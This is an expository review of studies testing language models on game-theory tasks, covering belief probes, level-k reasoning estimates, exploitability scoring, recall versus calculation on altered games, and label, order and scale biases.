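Sobotka and colleagues could not inspect the internals of GPT-5.4 mini, which OpenAI released in March 2026, so they asked it to state the probability of each of the opponent's actions. They then compared its play with the best response to that stated belief. Switching to the best response would have raised its expected payoff in 8.5% of trials in two-action games and 28.1% in three-action games. A player choosing at random would miss the best response in half of the two-action games and two thirds of the three-action games, so the extra action alone doesn't explain the threefold rise. The prompt gave all the payoffs, so finding the best response to a stated belief took at most nine multiplications, a few additions and a comparison.

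Some of these failures come from a preference for one answer label rather than from poor strategic reasoning. Llama often gave the best response a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled A, but a much lower one when it was labelled B. Swapping the labels showed that Llama favoured the letter itself, not the option listed first. GPT-5.4 mini leaned towards B. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were given room to reason in writing, were mostly free of this preference and stated more accurate beliefs about their opponents in almost every test. The payoff comparison covers only GPT-5.4 mini among the closed models, so it is still unknown how often written reasoning ends in an action that contradicts it.

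The study also tested how models update a prediction on new evidence. In one version, the prompt describes two possible types of opponent, the first of which plays A with probability 0.28 and the second with probability 0.63. Each time the opponent plays A, the odds in favour of the second type should be multiplied by 0.63/0.28 = 2.25, and each time it plays B, by 0.37/0.72 ≈ 0.51. A model that starts at even odds and sees three As and one B should be about 85% sure of the second type. The beliefs that the probe read from Llama moved by about the right amount in the early rounds, but too little in later ones. Updating also weakened in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but more slowly.

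A model that chooses the best response may not have predicted the other player correctly. In the hardest version, the two types of opponent differ in their payoffs, and the model has to derive each type's equilibrium strategy before it can tell which one it is facing. The probes were least accurate in this version, yet Llama chose the best response 94% of the time and Qwen3 32B 86%, more often than in the easier versions. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have worked directly from the stated payoffs and the opponent's past moves without identifying the type.

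### How many steps ahead

Predicting a naive opponent takes one step of reasoning about another mind, but an opponent may also be predicting the model, or predicting the model's prediction of it. Behavioural game theorists describe this with level-k reasoning, where k is the number of steps. A level-0 player doesn't reason about others, and theorists often assume that it chooses at random. A level-1 player gives the best response to a level-0 player, a level-2 player to a level-1 player, and so on. By this definition the naive Bob is a level-1 player, although Gandhi and colleagues call him level 0. The taught procedure makes the model a level-2 player.

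Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, estimated this depth for 22 models from 2024 and early 2025. One of their games comes from an experiment on people by Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson in 1994. It is symmetric, so one player's payoffs are enough to describe it:

| | Other plays first | Other plays second | Other plays third | Average |
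|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First action** | 47 | 51 | 28 | 42.0 |
| **Second action** | 44 | 11 | 43 | 32.7 |
| **Third action** | 43 | 91 | 11 | 48.3 |

A level-1 player treats the opponent as random and takes the third action, which has the highest average payoff. A level-2 player expects the third action and chooses the second, which earns 43 points against it. A level-3 player expects the second action and chooses the third, which earns 91. Higher levels keep alternating between these two actions. None of these players takes the first action, although both players choosing it is an equilibrium.

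Jia and colleagues ran each game 30 times per model and fitted a statistical model to the choices. It assumes that depth varies from one choice to the next, with an average of τ (tau), and that a player at each level expects a mixture of all the lower levels. If τ is 1.5, for example, 22% of choices are at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2 and the rest higher. The fitted model also allows for mistakes. A player at level k chooses an action with a probability proportional to

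exp(γ × k × expected payoff)

where γ (gamma) measures how strongly payoffs affect choices in that game. Deeper players therefore make fewer mistakes, and a level-0 player chooses at random. The researchers then look for the values of τ and γ that make the 30 observed choices most probable.

OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, along with DeepSeek-R1, had the highest estimates of τ in most of the 13 main games. On Stahl and Wilson's game, 17 of the tested set-ups scored above the human participants. But the estimates for a single model varied widely between games. o1 had a τ of 4.74 in the basic competitive game and 0.14 in the basic Prisoner's Dilemma, while DeepSeek-R1 had 0.08 in the competitive game and 2.72 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

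It is hard to believe that o1 thinks nearly five steps ahead in a three-by-three game and none in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting is dominant in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so every level from 1 upwards defects, and τ can only reflect how consistently a model defects. A model that cooperated every time, for whatever reason, would get an estimate near zero. The Stag Hunt has a similar problem. With the payoffs of 20, 7, 5 and 0 that Jia and colleagues use in one version, hunting the stag averages 10 against a player who chooses at random and hunting the hare averages 6, so every level from 1 upwards hunts the stag. A cautious player who expects the other to hunt the hare, and correctly responds by hunting the hare too, looks like a player who isn't reasoning.

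Another sign that the estimates depend heavily on the game is that o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 have identical values, to three decimal places, in all three versions of the Stag Hunt. We would expect this if both models gave the same answer in all 30 runs and the fitting procedure reached an upper limit. The basic competitive game also has a flaw. The researchers describe it as zero-sum, but the payoffs in four of its nine cells, as printed, don't add up to zero.

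Jia and colleagues also tested whether asking for step-by-step reasoning helps models that don't already reason before answering. Asking Claude 3 Opus to do this raised its τ from 1.13 to 4.26 in the basic competitive game but lowered it from 3.39 to 0.27 in the basic Stag Hunt. They conclude that the instruction helps mainly when a model starts from a low level. Given what τ measures in a Stag Hunt, the drop may only mean that Claude became more cautious after writing out the risks.

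### Games in which each level has its own action

Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, address this difficulty by setting a condition for a valid test. A game can measure depth of reasoning only up to the point where each level leads to a different action. The Prisoner's Dilemma fails this condition immediately. Battle of the Sexes fails soon after, because a player who starts by assuming a random opponent alternates between the two options as the level rises, so level 4 chooses the same action as level 2. Gandhi and colleagues had encountered this problem in 2023 when they tried an opponent that anticipates the taught reasoning and responds to it. Beating that opponent takes two more steps of reasoning, but the answer from the taught reasoning was still correct in about four fifths of the games.

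In one game that meets the condition, two players each name a whole number from 50 to 70 and receive that many points. A player whose number is exactly 2 below the other's gets 24 extra, and one whose number is exactly 1 below gets 8 extra. Suppose a level-0 player names 70. A level-1 player's best response is 68, which earns 92 points. Naming 69 would earn 77, and naming 70 would earn 70. A level-2 player's best response to 68 is 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10. Anyone who knows the level-0 number can work out a player's level from the number it names.

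A model could pass this test by noticing that it should subtract 2 at each step, so Zhang and Sarkar also designed a game in which that kind of shortcut fails. Five players sit in a ring and name numbers up to 20. Each player earns the number they name, plus 10 if it is exactly 3 below the left-hand neighbour's number and 3 if it is exactly 7 above the right-hand neighbour's. If level-0 players name 20, players at levels 1, 2 and 3 name 17, 14 and 11. Level-4 players name 18, because against neighbours who name 11, naming 8 earns 18 points and naming 18 earns 21.

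Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three open models (DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B) against opponents from level 0 to level 9, with reasoning turned on where available. In the condition where the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasons, the models generally reached the correct depth, and their actions agreed closely with the beliefs in their written reasoning. Their errors usually came from taking the wrong number of steps rather than from miscalculating a best response. The arithmetic that GPT-3.5 failed at is therefore no longer the main obstacle for these models, at least when the prompt states the payoffs and describes the opponent.

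In the other condition, the models received no description of the opponent. They could request 30 of its past moves and had to infer its level from those. The researchers added noise to the moves, controlled by a precision setting of 1, 3 or 10. In the game with numbers from 50 to 70, a level-1 opponent names 68 in about 29 of 30 moves at the highest precision. At the lowest, it does so in only about 3, and even a perfect reasoner would struggle to identify its level. Failures at low precision therefore reveal little about the models, but Zhang and Sarkar think the level can be reliably inferred at a precision of 10. Accuracy fell sharply when the models had to infer the level from past play, though the size of the drop varied by game. The models did substantially better when their written reasoning explicitly worked through what the opponent was thinking.

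## Recalling familiar games and calculating new ones

The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 appears in many textbooks and web pages, usually with the remark that both players should defect. A language model trained on such pages can learn to associate the table with the answer. If a prompt states all the payoffs and the model defects, it may have compared the numbers, or it may just have recognised the game. The name, the labels "cooperate" and "defect", and the familiar numbers could each be enough for the model to recognise it.

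To tell recall from calculation, researchers need games for which a remembered answer is missing or wrong. Nie and colleagues drew payoffs at random, left out all names, and concluded that success on well-known games comes from recall. They criticize Gandhi and colleagues' 2023 tests, among others, on the same grounds, although those tests scored answers against a naive opponent rather than the textbook equilibrium.

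### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

In these zero-sum games, Nie and colleagues score the model's two lists of probabilities by their exploitability. Let A be the matrix of Row's payoffs, p the list of Row's probabilities and q the list of Column's. Aq then lists what Row would average by always playing each row against q. Similarly, pA lists what Row would average if Column always played each column against p. Row wants the largest number in Aq, and Column, who pays Row, wants the smallest number in pA. The exploitability is

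max(Aq) − min(pA)

The players' total gain from switching is max(Aq) − min(pA). If Row currently averages v, Row can gain max(Aq) − v and Column can gain v − min(pA), and v cancels when the two gains are added.

Take this game:

| | Column: first | Column: second |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: first** | 3 | −1 |
| **Row: second** | −2 | 1 |

In equilibrium, Row plays the first row with probability 3/7 and Column plays the first column with probability 2/7. If Row plays this mix, Row's expected payoff is 3/7 × 3 − 4/7 × 2 = 1/7 against the first column and −3/7 + 4/7 = 1/7 against the second. Against Column's mix, each row also has an expected payoff of 1/7. Therefore max(Aq) and min(pA) are equal, so the exploitability is zero.

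Now suppose both players choose each action half the time. The two rows average 1 and −0.5 for Row, so max(Aq) is 1. The two columns average 0.5 and 0 for Row, so min(pA) is 0. The exploitability is the difference, 1. Row could gain 0.75 points by always playing the first row, and Column could gain 0.25 by always playing the second column.

To compare games with different payoffs, the researchers divide the exploitability by twice the range of the payoffs. The range here is 3 − (−2) = 5, so the normalised exploitability is 1/10 = 0.1. An answer succeeds if its exploitability is below 0.10. This means the normalised exploitability, because the appendix defines success as a reward above 0.90, and the reward is 1 minus the normalised exploitability. Equal probabilities therefore narrowly fail in this game.

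The threshold is fairly lenient, since an answer can pass even when the gains the two players miss add up to almost a fifth of the payoff range. For example, if Row plays each row half the time and Column plays the first column a third of the time, neither probability is exactly right, but the normalised exploitability is about 0.03, so the answer passes.

Exploitability also changes gradually with the payoffs. If no payoff moves by more than d, then max(Aq) and min(pA) each move by at most d, so the exploitability of a given answer moves by at most 2d. The equilibrium, however, can jump. As the payoffs in matching pennies shrink, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads half the time, until the payoffs reach zero and every pair of strategies becomes an equilibrium. A solver might then return heads for both players.

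### A small model on anonymous matrices

The main model in the study is Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters. Nie and colleagues drew whole-number payoffs from −9 to 9, generated 50 games of each size and collected four answers per game. A game counted as solved if at least one of the four answers passed. The table shows the percentage of games solved. Its last three rows are for versions of the model that the researchers trained only on 2×2 and 3×3 games.

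| | 2×2 | 3×3 | 5×5 | 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 34 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Untrained model with three solved examples | 10 | 2 | 0 | – |
| Equal probabilities for all actions | 18 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Maximin rule | 72 | 74 | 28 | 10 |
| Trained on a solver's answers | 100 | 97 | 61 | 32 |
| The same, first answer only | 100 | 84 | 33 | 12 |
| Trained on exploitability | 85 | 66 | 37 | 18 |

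The researchers write that the untrained model has perfect accuracy on textbook games, and they attribute the drop on anonymous games to the loss of names and other clues. However, they give no table of the textbook scores, and the anonymous games also differ in that they are zero-sum, some require randomising, and the model has to write probabilities for both players. A cleaner test would present the same matrix in the same format with and without its name.

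The maximin rule suggests a simpler explanation for the low scores. Under this rule, each player finds the worst result of each action and picks the action whose worst result is best, without predicting anything or calculating a probability. The rule solves 72% of the 2×2 games, while the model solves 34%.

It does so well because most random 2×2 zero-sum games don't require randomising. They require it only if the two largest payoffs are diagonally opposite, as 3 and 1 are in the example above. That happens one time in three, since the second-largest payoff is equally likely to be in any of the three remaining cells. In the other two thirds of games, the maximin rule finds the exact equilibrium. We would therefore expect about 33 of the 50 games to be easy in this way, and the model solved 17 of the 50. Even if all 17 were easy, it missed about half of the easy games with four attempts at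 each. So the model either calculated badly or failed to write its answers properly, and we can't infer from either failing how it answers questions about the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Some of the untrained 9B model's failures may well be formatting errors, since the reply has to be valid JSON with nothing else. Under the same rule, the larger Qwen3-32B gave valid output only 8% of the time and solved none of the 2×2 games. Nie and colleagues sensibly don't treat this as a test of its reasoning. But their main results give no valid-output rate for the untrained 9B model, so they don't rule out formatting errors there.

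The three solved examples provide some evidence that formatting wasn't the model's only problem. They show the required format, so adding them should have raised the score if format was the main obstacle, but the score on 2×2 games fell from 34% to 10%. The researchers suspect that the model matched the new game to an example instead of solving it. Even if it did, copying from the examples isn't evidence that the model remembered textbook games.

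### Training on small games

Nie and colleagues trained the model in two ways. One version learned to imitate equilibria a solver had calculated. The other never saw an equilibrium and received only a reward for low exploitability. Both improved on game sizes they had not trained on. Imitation raised success on 5×5 games from 2% to 61%, or 33% if only the first answer counts. Training on exploitability was less reliable, with three runs reaching 58%, 40% and 14%.

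Since every game had fresh payoffs, the trained models can't have memorised the answers. The researchers also checked whether the models respected basic symmetries. Shuffling the rows and columns should only reorder the probabilities, and adding a constant to every payoff or multiplying them all by a positive number should leave them unchanged. These changes moved the reward by 0.02 to 0.05 on average, which is small, though 0.05 is half of the 0.10 allowance for a successful answer.

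Performance fell sharply at around twelve actions per player, where the imitating model solved about 1% of random games. To find out why, the researchers first added irrelevant text to 3×3 games until the prompts were as long as those for 12×12 games. Success stayed at 83%, so prompt length did not explain the drop.

They then hid 3×3 games inside 12×12 matrices by adding actions that no sensible player would use. We can do the same to the 2×2 example:

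| | Column: first | Column: second | Column: third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: first** | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| **Row: second** | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| **Row: third** | −3 | −3 | −3 |

Row has no reason to play the third row, which is worse than either of the others against every column. Once we remove it, Column has no reason to play the third column, which loses 4 points whatever Row does. The equilibrium is still 3/7 and 2/7. With this kind of padding, the imitating model solved 95% of the 12×12 games on average over three training runs, and the model trained on exploitability solved 90% in the one run tested. When the extra actions had random payoffs instead, they solved 6% and 2%. The untrained model solved no games of either kind.

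Nie and colleagues conclude that the trained models had learned to recognise useless actions. They argue that a model which merely spotted the small game inside the large one should also have succeeded with random padding. But random padding changes the equilibrium, so such a model could still fail there. In the random version, the small game was always in the top-left corner. If it was also there in the version padded with useless actions, a model that solved the corner and gave every other action a probability of zero would produce the same pattern of results. Moving the small game around the matrix would help distinguish between the two explanations.

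Formatting can't fully explain the collapse at size 12, which the paper calls an "output-interface failure". The imitating model gave valid output for 99% of 12×12 games but solved almost none. A version trained to write out intermediate steps gave valid answers 93% of the time and solved 4% of the games. The difficulty in large games therefore seems to be mostly the calculation.

Success rates are also hard to compare across game sizes. When payoffs were drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, playing every action with equal probability solved 33% of 8×8 games and every 20×20 game, because the advantages of different actions tend to average out in large random matrices.

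In *GIFT*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models on matrix games to build broader skills. They rewarded the models for choosing equilibrium actions in nine textbook games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt. The score on matrix games rose from 7% to 44% for the 1.5B model and from 40% to 64% for the 7B model. Since there were only nine games to learn, much of this gain could come from recall.

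To discourage memorisation, Lyu and colleagues shifted all the payoffs up or down by 100 and multiplied some matrices by −1. Shifting the payoffs preserves the equilibria, but multiplying by −1 can change them because it turns the best action into the worst. Lyu and colleagues write that both changes preserve the equilibria. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, multiplying by −1 gives payoffs of −5, −3, −1 and 0, which makes cooperating dominant. If the scoring kept the original answers, it sometimes rewarded models for choosing wrongly.

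The effects on other tasks were mixed. The 1.5B model's success rate at tic-tac-toe rose from 1% to 34%, but the 7B model's fell from 40% to 23%. On the MATH500 mathematics problems, the models gained 2 and 3.6 percentage points. The largest gain was on a test of social reasoning, where the 1.5B model improved from 28% to 64%. But training the same model on mathematics, tic-tac-toe or a word game also raised its score to between 61% and 66%, so the gain was probably not specific to matrix games. The model may just have become better at following instructions.

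### Stronger models on unfamiliar matrices

Models do far better on matrices without famous names when they have room to reason and a simpler answer format. Only a few of the 144 types of game in *TMGBench* are textbook favourites. The model lists the cells that are equilibria, or returns an empty list if there are none without randomising. In the 2025 results, Qwen3-32B, which almost never gave valid output in Nie and colleagues' tests, scored 99%. DeepSeek's reasoning model also scored 99%, and o3-mini scored 93%.

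Qwen's two scores show how much a bad result can depend on the answer format, although they are not directly comparable because finding a cell is easier than calculating probabilities. Older models also scored much higher when told to reason step by step. GPT-4o rose from 52% to 80% and Gemma 3 27B from 21% to 86%. Recalling an answer requires little written reasoning, so gains this large suggest that the models were calculating.

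A language model can also calculate a mixed equilibrium. In a worked example in *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Grok correctly solves the zero-sum game with rows (5, 6) and (7, 4). Row plays the first row with probability 3/4, Column plays each column half the time, and the value is 5.5. This is only one example, and the arithmetic is easy for any model that can do school algebra.

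A model may work out more of the solution than its answer shows. Sobotka and colleagues also gave their three open models zero-sum games with random payoffs. Their probes recovered the equilibrium more accurately than the models' answers did. The same kind of probe, given only the payoffs, did little better than chance, so the models must have done some of the calculation themselves.

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, found a similar gap between calculating an equilibrium and playing it in six current models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They played a version of matching pennies in which one of Row's prizes is larger than the rest. In one case, the stated payoffs are:

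| | Column: left | Column: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: top** | $80, $10 | $10, $20 |
| **Row: bottom** | $10, $20 | $20, $10 |

In equilibrium, Row plays top half the time, the only frequency that makes left and right equally good for Column. Column plays left one time in eight to make top less attractive. But with reasoning turned on, the models chose top in 95 to 99.7% of their replies as Row. In an experiment published in 2001, 96% of people also chose top.

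Foster read a random sample of 68 replies and found that the models could calculate the equilibrium, which we might not have guessed from their choices alone. In all 16 replies from Gemma 4 31B, all 12 from Qwen3.8 27B and all 20 from Haiku playing as Column, the model calculated the correct probabilities and then argued for a single action. One reply included the explanation "But since I have to pick one". Some of the games had the same payoff ratios as the published experiment, but others did not, so the models were probably not just repeating a remembered answer.

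In a separate task with no opponent, Foster told the models which probabilities to use. When the probabilities were unequal, Haiku and Gemini chose the more likely action every time. A random-number tool reduced the average error for all six models from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less. But in the game itself, some models often didn't use the tool. An opponent who knew the models' habits could still have earned about 4 to 14% more than at equilibrium against four of the six.

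A model can calculate the equilibrium correctly and still fail a test that asks for one action. Nie and colleagues avoid this problem by asking for probabilities.

### Familiar games with altered payoffs

Another way to detect recall is to keep a famous game's labels but change its incentives, so that the remembered answer is wrong. *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) did this with the Prisoner's Dilemma and Rock-Paper-Scissors. It tested models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large.

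In the unaltered Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 4 points each and two defectors get 2 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 1. One altered version keeps these payoffs but renames the actions after the Stag Hunt's. Another keeps the names "cooperate" and "defect" but uses Stag Hunt payoffs. Two cooperators then get 6 each, two defectors get 2 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 1. With these payoffs, defecting is no longer dominant, and cooperating is better if the chance that the other player cooperates is more than one in three.

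The stronger models played much the same when only the labels changed, while Mistral Large became less consistent. The models had more difficulty when the payoffs changed. Many moved towards cooperation, some of them late, and Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 often stayed with the safer action. Georgousis and colleagues interpret this as a limited ability to recalculate incentives.

A high score in the altered game is weaker evidence than it looks that a model responded to the new payoffs. Over 16 rounds of the ordinary game, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Llama 3.3 cooperated every time against a copy of themselves, earning 64 points each. Always cooperating with a cooperative partner would also earn a model the maximum of 96 points in the altered game, even if its choices did not depend on the new payoffs.

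In the altered Rock-Paper-Scissors, Paper wins 3 points from Rock instead of 1, and the other results stay the same. Many models continued to play all three moves about equally. The equilibrium is now Rock 1/5, Paper 1/5 and Scissors 3/5, which we can check by calculating what each move earns against it:

- Rock: −3 × 1/5 + 1 × 3/5 = 0
- Paper: 3 × 1/5 − 1 × 3/5 = 0
- Scissors: −1 × 1/5 + 1 × 1/5 = 0

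The right response to the larger prize for Paper beating Rock is to play more Scissors, the one move that can't win or lose that prize. Georgousis and colleagues instead treat a shift towards the moves with higher rewards as a sign of adaptation. By that standard, a model that played more Paper would look better than one that moved towards equilibrium.

The total points can't show the difference either. Two players who choose evenly among the moves average zero, as do two players at equilibrium. The mistake shows up in the points only against an opponent who exploits it. An opponent who always played Paper against an even mix would win, on average, (3 − 1)/3 = 2/3 of a point per round, or 16 points over the study's 24 rounds. A better test would compare how often each move occurs with its equilibrium frequency.

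Changing how a game is described doesn't necessarily stop a model from recognising it. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) tests models on disguised versions of tic-tac-toe and Nim, a game about removing objects from piles. These versions keep the original structure but describe the positions and moves differently. The models' performance hardly changed overall, and with the milder disguises they often named the original game in their reasoning. They did so much less often with the two hardest disguises. Steady performance is better evidence of calculation in those cases, though a model can recognise a game without saying so.

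A matrix game with new payoffs may still be familiar to a model. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) covers 2,416 computer-generated two-by-two games that belong to 12 types, all well studied and common in training data. A model could recognise a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 9.6, 7.9, 4.4 and 4.2 and recall that defecting is best. But it would first have to put the payoffs in order, and in a game this small that already requires most of the comparisons needed to find the dominant action.

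### Games generated from scratch

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to generate new rules as well as new numbers for two-player card games with betting and hidden cards. In one game, each player gets three cards from a deck of eight and puts in three chips. Players can bet, pay for a risky look at an opponent's card and draw another card before comparing hands. A pair of Jacks adds 3 points to a hand, and each King subtracts 3.

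Each model gets the full rulebook, the information its player would have and a list of legal moves. The rules state how chips change hands, but the model gets no payoff matrix. To compare two moves, it has to work out what each would lead to and what the opponent may hold and do.

Shadarevian and colleagues accepted 2,000 of 12,351 generated games, selected 50 that differed widely, and had twelve models play 40,412 matches. An earlier version of their study had nine models and just over 36,000 matches. The models played each deal twice with the seats swapped, so that good cards would not decide the ranking. GPT-6 Astra came first, at 0.72 chips a game above average, but its lead over GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro was within the margin of error. Llama 3.3 70B came last, at 2.56 chips a game below average.

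A ranking shows only which models play better, so the researchers also calculated the equilibrium for 27 of the 50 games. Against an equilibrium player, the five strongest models tested almost broke even, losing an average of 0.004 chips a deal, while the three weakest lost 0.88. Against such an opponent, 99.1% of GPT-6 Astra's decisions were as good as any alternative. These models can't have memorised the solutions, so Nie and colleagues' conclusion about a small model doesn't extend to the best current ones. Shadarevian and colleagues didn't intend to rule out the use of general strategic knowledge, such as what a model has learned from poker, and they point out that new games don't do so.

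Breaking even with an equilibrium player is easier than playing the equilibrium. In matching pennies, a player who always shows heads still breaks even on average against an opponent who randomises evenly. The strongest models in the tournament almost always gave the same answer in the same situation, so a better-informed opponent might have exploited them. The researchers estimated the possible gain one decision at a time and found it was only about 0.06 chips a deal. The solved games were also mostly the easier ones, because the hardest were too large to solve on one machine.

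The tournament results also fit the earlier finding that models choose better when someone else supplies the prediction. In one experiment, models played against computer programs with fixed strategies. On five solved games, their responses to the program were scored from 0 (the worst possible) to 1 (the best possible). When the prompt included the program's strategy, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored about 1. Without it, they scored 0.81 and 0.71, respectively.

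## Changing the wording, order, scale or story while the payoffs stay fixed

One test keeps a game's incentives the same and changes, for example, the order of the options, the letters that stand for them, the size of the numbers or the story around them. A model that chooses by comparing payoffs should make the same choice in each version, though it should often change its choice when researchers alter the payoffs of a familiar game. Researchers don't need to know the right answer to test whether a model's choice stays the same. If the model usually picks one action in one version and the other action in an equivalent version, something besides the payoffs is affecting its choice.

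### Which changes leave the incentives alone

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number only changes the units, like converting dollars to cents. Adding the same constant to every payoff is just as harmless. To see why, take the formula for the value of an action, Σ p(b) × u(a, b), and replace each payoff u with m × u + c, where m is positive. The new value is

Σ p(b) × (m × u(a, b) + c) = m × Σ p(b) × u(a, b) + c

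because the probabilities add up to 1. The change treats every action alike, so the actions keep their ranking whatever the player expects the other to do. Best responses therefore stay the same, and so do all equilibria, including mixed ones. Here is the Prisoner's Dilemma at three scales:

| Scale | T, R, P, S | Gain from defecting against a cooperator | Gain from defecting against a defector |
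|---|---|---|---|
| × 0.1 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| × 1 | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| × 10 | 50, 30, 10, 0 | 20 | 10 |

Both gains are positive at every scale, so defecting is always dominant.

The result assumes a player who always takes the best response. A player who sometimes makes mistakes, but makes fewer when more is at stake, would defect more reliably as the payoffs grow. In the formula that Jia and colleagues fitted to models' choices, multiplying the payoffs by ten has the same effect as multiplying γ by ten.

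The order and names of the options are also irrelevant in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they can matter in a game with several equilibria. Two players in a Stag Hunt who both take the first option on the list will reach an equilibrium, so a player might sensibly use the order as a cue. The economist Thomas Schelling called such cues focal points. A model that changes its choice when the options are reordered or renamed therefore gives clearer evidence of faulty reasoning in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in the Stag Hunt.

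### Swapping the order and the letters

In *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?*, Herr, Acero and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B, all now old models, on the Prisoner's Dilemma (payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0) and the Stag Hunt (5, 4, 2 and 0). The prompt called the actions A and B and didn't name the game. The researchers varied which letter came first, which letter stood for cooperating, and whether each player's goal was its own gain or the common gain, which made 16 prompts per game. They ran each prompt 100 times, both with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer.

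A stands for cooperating in half of the prompts and for defecting in the other half. A player who chose based on the payoffs and goals would therefore answer A half the time, whichever letter came first. The table shows how often each model answered A in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| | Answer only, A first | Answer only, B first | With reasoning, A first | With reasoning, B first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
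| GPT-3.5 | 66% | 0% | 57% | 51% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 25% | 15% | 37% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 75% | 25% | 68% |
| Llama-3-8B | 100% | 50% | 49% | 52% |

Without reasoning, GPT-3.5 favoured the first option and GPT-4o favoured the second. Order had only a weak effect on GPT-4-Turbo, but it chose B about 80% of the time overall, so it seems to have favoured the letter itself.

Llama-3-8B's choices did not depend on the payoffs. The combined results for order and goals show that, without reasoning, the model answered B only when B came first and the model's goal was the common gain. In every other case it answered A, whichever letter stood for cooperating.

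Herr and colleagues nevertheless report a weak or insignificant "payoff bias" for Llama. This is their term for a tendency to go for the largest possible gain without considering what the other player will do. They test for it by checking whether the chosen letter depends on the payoffs attached to it. But a good player's choice would also depend on them in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the choice of a model that ignored the payoffs would not, so a low value isn't reassuring.

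Their third bias, "behavioural bias", concerns the goals. Changing the goal changes the game itself, so it can rightly change the action, but it shouldn't favour a particular letter once we average over both ways of assigning letters to actions. With reasoning, however, GPT-3.5 answered A in 78% of Prisoner's Dilemma runs when its goal was the common gain and 30% when its goal was its own gain.

To measure the cost of these biases, Herr and colleagues compared each model's accuracy when its bias pointed to the correct action with its accuracy when the bias pointed away from it. Across the two games, the average gap was 31 percentage points for GPT-3.5, 21 for GPT-4-Turbo, 34 for GPT-4o and 27 for Llama. These figures need some caution for three reasons:

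- A model that favours one option will inevitably be right more often when that option is correct, so the gap partly restates the bias.
- The researchers analysed each model's most probable answer, so 100 runs of an answer-only prompt mostly repeat the same answer. The evidence is closer to 16 observations than to 1,600.
- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they count defecting as correct for a player who wants the common gain and faces a selfish partner. But if the partner defects, cooperating gives the two players 3 points in total and defecting gives them 2.

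The comparison of letters in the table doesn't depend on the third point, because it needs no correct answers.

Asking for reasoning reduced the average gap for every model except GPT-4-Turbo, whose gap in the Prisoner's Dilemma rose from about 5 points to 28. Its replies suggest that this happened because it fitted its arguments to an option's letter. In one Stag Hunt, it answered B both before and after the letters were swapped. When B meant hunting the hare, it chose B because the hare guaranteed at least 2 points. After the swap, it called hunting the stag "safer", although it had noted that the stag could bring 0 points.

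Adding the names of the games to the prompt reduced the biases in GPT-4o. In the runs with reasoning, its share of defections in the Prisoner's Dilemma rose from 38% to 70%, close to the 75% that the researchers count as correct. The payoffs hadn't changed, so GPT-4o was probably drawing on training data about the named game.

A preference for one letter can also make a model's choices resemble people's. In an earlier experiment with a game like the Stag Hunt, people chose the cooperative action, labelled B, more often than the selfish one. GPT-4o did the same. When Herr and colleagues swapped the labels, GPT-4o still chose B more often, although B was now the selfish action.

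Sobotka and colleagues found that letter preferences had mostly disappeared in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but small models remain common in this research, and researchers don't always swap the labels. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, September 2026) tested four open models with seven to nine billion parameters in repeated games, with and without a one-sentence message before each round. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, the Stag Hunt and Harmony, and the cooperative action was labelled A in all four. The messages raised the share of A choices by 18 to 23 percentage points, which may reflect more cooperation, but a stronger preference for the letter A would produce the same result.

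Their main measure, how often a player changes its action from one round to the next, avoids this difficulty because it treats the two letters alike. The messages reduced this rate from 64% to 19%. Without messages, Qwen 2.5 7B switched in at least 85% of transitions in every game, and in 99.8% in Harmony, where cooperating is dominant. Lorè and colleagues note that a tendency to avoid repeating the last action would fit this pattern. Testing this would require changing how the prompt presents earlier rounds, which they did not do.

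### The same game at ten scales

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ran the rescaling test on five commercial models. They multiplied the penalties in FAIRGAME's Prisoner's Dilemma (0, 2, 6 and 10) by each of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Two defectors therefore each get a penalty of 0.06 at the smallest scale and 6,000 at the largest.

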